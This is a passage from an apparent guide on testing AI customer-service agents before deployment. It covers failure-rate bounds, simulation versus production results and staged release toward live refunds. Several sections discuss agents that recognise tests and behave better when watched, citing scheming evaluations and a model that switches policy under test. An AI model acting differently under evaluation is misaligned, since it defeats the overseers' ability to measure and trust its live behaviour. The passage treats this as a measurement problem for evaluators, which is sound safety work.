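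Clean runs are weaker evidence when the failure is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much 520 clean runs should change the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds shift towards the lower one by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

When failures are rare, a developer can learn more from a scenario that better separates careful agents from careless ones than from additional runs. Suppose a fraudster's message would fool a careless agent 90% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time. If the agent correctly refuses once, the odds that it is careful rise by a factor of nine. However, testing with many such messages shows how the agent handles fraud, but not how often it will fail across the shop's ordinary mix of requests.

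A list of forbidden actions covers only failures that the developer has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. They build on a 1953 method that estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 500 runs of the refund agent include five kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is about 1%. Their bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The method still depends on somebody noticing each new failure when it happens.

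### Correcting for recognition

These bounds describe how the agent behaves in the simulation. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its live failure rate could be higher. Suppose it recognises the simulation in a share *d* of runs. The measured failure rate is then

*m* = *d* × *q*₀ + (1 − *d*) × *q*₁

where *q*₀ is the failure rate when the agent recognises the simulation and *q*₁ is the rate when it doesn't. The developer wants to know *q*₁, because that is the rate real customers would face if the agent treats live work as real. Rearranging gives

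*q*₁ = (*m* − *d* × *q*₀) / (1 − *d*)

If *d* = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0, then after 1,000 clean runs *m* could be as high as 0.3%, and *q*₁ as high as 0.3% / 0.1 = 3%. Only about 100 of the runs provided any evidence about live behaviour, which gives the same bound, 3/100. The developer would need about 10,000 clean runs to lower the bound on *q*₁ to 0.3%.

The value of 0.9 is made up. Setting *q*₀ to 0 is the worst case, because any failures in the recognised runs would account for part of *m* and leave less for *q*₁. The developer therefore doesn't need to know *q*₀, but the bound depends on *d*, which is hard to measure. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, described earlier, the model wrote in 27% of runs that it was in an alignment test, while a separate copy classified 99.99% of the runs as tests. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound on *q*₁ would be 0.4% if *d* were 27%, but there would be no useful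 bound if *d* were 99.99%.

The formula also assumes that the agent is equally likely to recognise every kind of scenario. If it recognises all the staged frauds and none of the routine refunds, the unrecognised runs contain no evidence about how it handles fraud. The formula also assumes that an agent fooled by the mock acts as it would on the live service, which may be false if the mock is inaccurate.

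Kaur considers a model that switches to one fixed policy whenever it infers that it is being tested. More tests of such a model measure that policy more precisely but provide little evidence of how the model behaves otherwise.

### Simulated results compared with production

The customers in these tests are often language models too, and they can be easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators on τ-bench and found that the simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated agents' success rates. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points between simulators in tests by Seshadri and colleagues, cited in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

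Comparisons between agents seem more reliable than their scores. In *GAUGE* (2026), using a different model to play the customer changed the average scores but not the order of 25 agents. A simulation may therefore show which of two versions is better even if it can't predict how often either will fail.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulation to decide which versions of its customer-service agents to try on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* describes tests of the bank's Card Delivery agent with Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. When the agent called a tool, Snowglobe passed the call to the language model playing the customer. That model had a few starting facts about the customer's account and rules for keeping its answers consistent, but no database.

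The researchers compared four versions of the agent that Nubank had already released, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. A language model applied the same five pass-or-fail checks to both sets, including whether a card reissue had failed. The table gives the average failure rate across the five checks.

| Version | Failure rate in production | Failure rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
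| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped versions 1 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74, and five of the six possible pairs were in the right order (a Kendall's tau of 0.67). With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six, so the result is encouraging but weak. The rates were less reliable than the order, and version 2's rate was 12 percentage points too high.

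The simulator's design made a large difference. The researchers built a simpler simulator, in which one prompted model played the customer and another answered the tool calls, and it ranked version 4, the best in production, as the worst. Snowglobe's simulated customers weren't especially lifelike. They wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a successor, Card Management, and compared it with the old agent on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, and satisfaction also rose. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations, the bank picked a different model for the agent. In another live test, the new model raised that share by 8.8 points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

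These live tests are good evidence that the new agents were better than the ones they replaced. They're weaker evidence that simulation was the reason, because Nubank didn't develop a comparable agent without it. Of the 16 authors, 14 work at Nubank and two at Guardrails AI, so both companies have an interest in a good result. The authors acknowledge that the method doesn't test backend behaviour, delays, lasting records or side effects. The checks also measured failures that happen in about a third of conversations, so the comparison provides very little evidence about a failure as rare as a forbidden refund in one of every 1,000 conversations.

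DoorDash, a delivery company, has a similar system that sends all of its support chatbot's tool calls to mocks. InfoQ's *DoorDash Builds LLM Conversation Simulator to Test Customer Support Chatbots at Scale* (2026) reports that changes tested this way cut the chatbot's rate of made-up statements by roughly 90% before release. This figure doesn't show how large the improvement was with real customers.

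### From the mock to live refunds

If an agent passes in simulation but could still have a 3% failure rate, it shouldn't get full access immediately. The developer can make one part of the environment real at a time, so that each step tests something the mock could not.

| Step | What becomes real | What it tests that the mock could not |
|---|---|---|
| Provider test mode | The provider's code | Whether the agent's requests work under the provider's own rules |
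| Live reads with simulated writes | Customers' requests and records | Unexpected requests, missing data |
| Human approval of proposed writes | Refunds and emails that a person approves | Whether live refunds go through, how customers respond |
| Live writes with small limits | Refunds and emails that nobody checks first | How the agent performs without supervision |

Provider test mode replaces the mock's rules with Stripe's own, but the customers are still invented, and the agent may still recognise a test.

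In a setup often called shadow mode, the agent reads live data and its writes are simulated, so it works on real requests while staff handle the same cases as usual. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends this step to measure how often real inputs fall outside what the developer tested, and to find privacy leaks before they do harm. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) adds that it can reveal employees' unrecorded corrections and unreliable connections between systems. The developer can also compare the agent's proposed refund with the one staff issued, though staff make mistakes too.

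The agent's Stripe key should allow it to read charges but not create refunds, in case a write gets past the redirection. Live reads can also contradict simulated writes. If the agent issues a simulated refund of $40 and then looks up the charge, Stripe still returns an `amount_refunded` of 0. The proxy could add the simulated refund to Stripe's reply, but ending the run at the agent's first write is simpler. Either way, customers never receive the agent's messages, so the developer can't see how they would respond.

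The agent first affects real customers at the stage where a person approves each write. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that holds each proposed call and shows the reviewer its exact arguments, the agent's reason for it and a preview of the change. Each approval expires and applies only to that call, so the agent can't get approval for a $40 refund and then send one for $120.

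If reviewers check 300 varied proposals and find no forbidden action, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of forbidden actions for real requests. That bound depends on the reviewers noticing mistakes, and someone who has approved 200 good refunds in a row may stop reading them. The shop can test for this by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that the gateway will never carry out. An agent that knows a person will check its work may also behave differently once the checks stop.

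Limits on live writes should keep losses on even a bad day to an amount the shop can afford. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends limits on calls, changes and spending, and a circuit breaker that hands the case to a person after repeated failures. The shop could allow refunds of up to $50, one per order and 20 a day, so it could lose at most $1,000 a day. The one-per-order limit also stops the agent from repeating a $40 refund. The key should permit only refunds and the necessary lookups, and the gateway should enforce the limits from outside the agent's container.

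Some published advice is against letting the refund agent take this step. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, limits unsupervised operation to reversible actions that people have approved in advance, and most refunds aren't reversible. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. A shop with few refunds could reasonably keep human approval permanently, since removing the reviewer would save little time.

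### Documented deployments

The most detailed account of a gradual release is *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026), from the company T-Tech. It describes an agent that learned customer support from records of human operators' work. The agent first proposed actions for operators to approve or correct. It then began to carry out actions that a second model rated as likely to be correct, while an operator still reviewed the end of each session. Finally, it completed some sessions alone.

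Operators accepted 85% to 92% of proposals to click a button, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of proposed messages. About 37% of rejections reflected an operator's preferences or an optional step, so the rejection rate overstates how often the agent was wrong. After release, the agent completed 45% of sessions by itself. In a week-long comparison with about 15,500 customers in each group, operators' time per customer fell 39%, with no significant change in quality. A person still had to approve irreversible changes to an account.

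T-Tech's process had no mock stage, so it is evidence for the later steps of the sequence but not for the move from a mock to a live service. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a less formal version. Developers at first approve every file edit and command, then switch to autonomous mode as they gain confidence, though their confidence may not match the agent's failure rate. There doesn't seem to be a published account of a company taking one agent through every step from a mock to unsupervised writes.

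### When to return to simulation

A set of clean runs applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and API. A new model needs a full set of simulated runs, even if it scores higher on benchmarks, and so does a change to the model's settings. In Nubank's tests, changing one model's reasoning setting from off to low cut the rate of incomplete conversations from 60.8% to 18.0%, but raised failures in looking up information from 21.2% to 36.4%. The shop should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, because otherwise the model could change without the shop choosing to change it.

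Editing the prompt or a tool's description can affect unrelated requests, so the developer should rerun all the scenarios, not only those that prompted the edit. A new tool or a wider permission also requires new scenarios and probably a longer list of forbidden actions. If the API changes, the developer should update the mock and rerun the affected scenarios, as described earlier.

An agent that starts failing at one type of request can keep its live access for the others. T-Tech monitors each type separately. If quality falls for one, the agent goes back to proposing actions of that type for approval, and the company retrains and recalibrates it before letting it act alone again. A shop could do the same if its agent started mishandling refunds for damaged items. The developer should also turn each live failure into a scenario for the mock, and confirm there that the fix works before the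 agent handles those refunds alone again.
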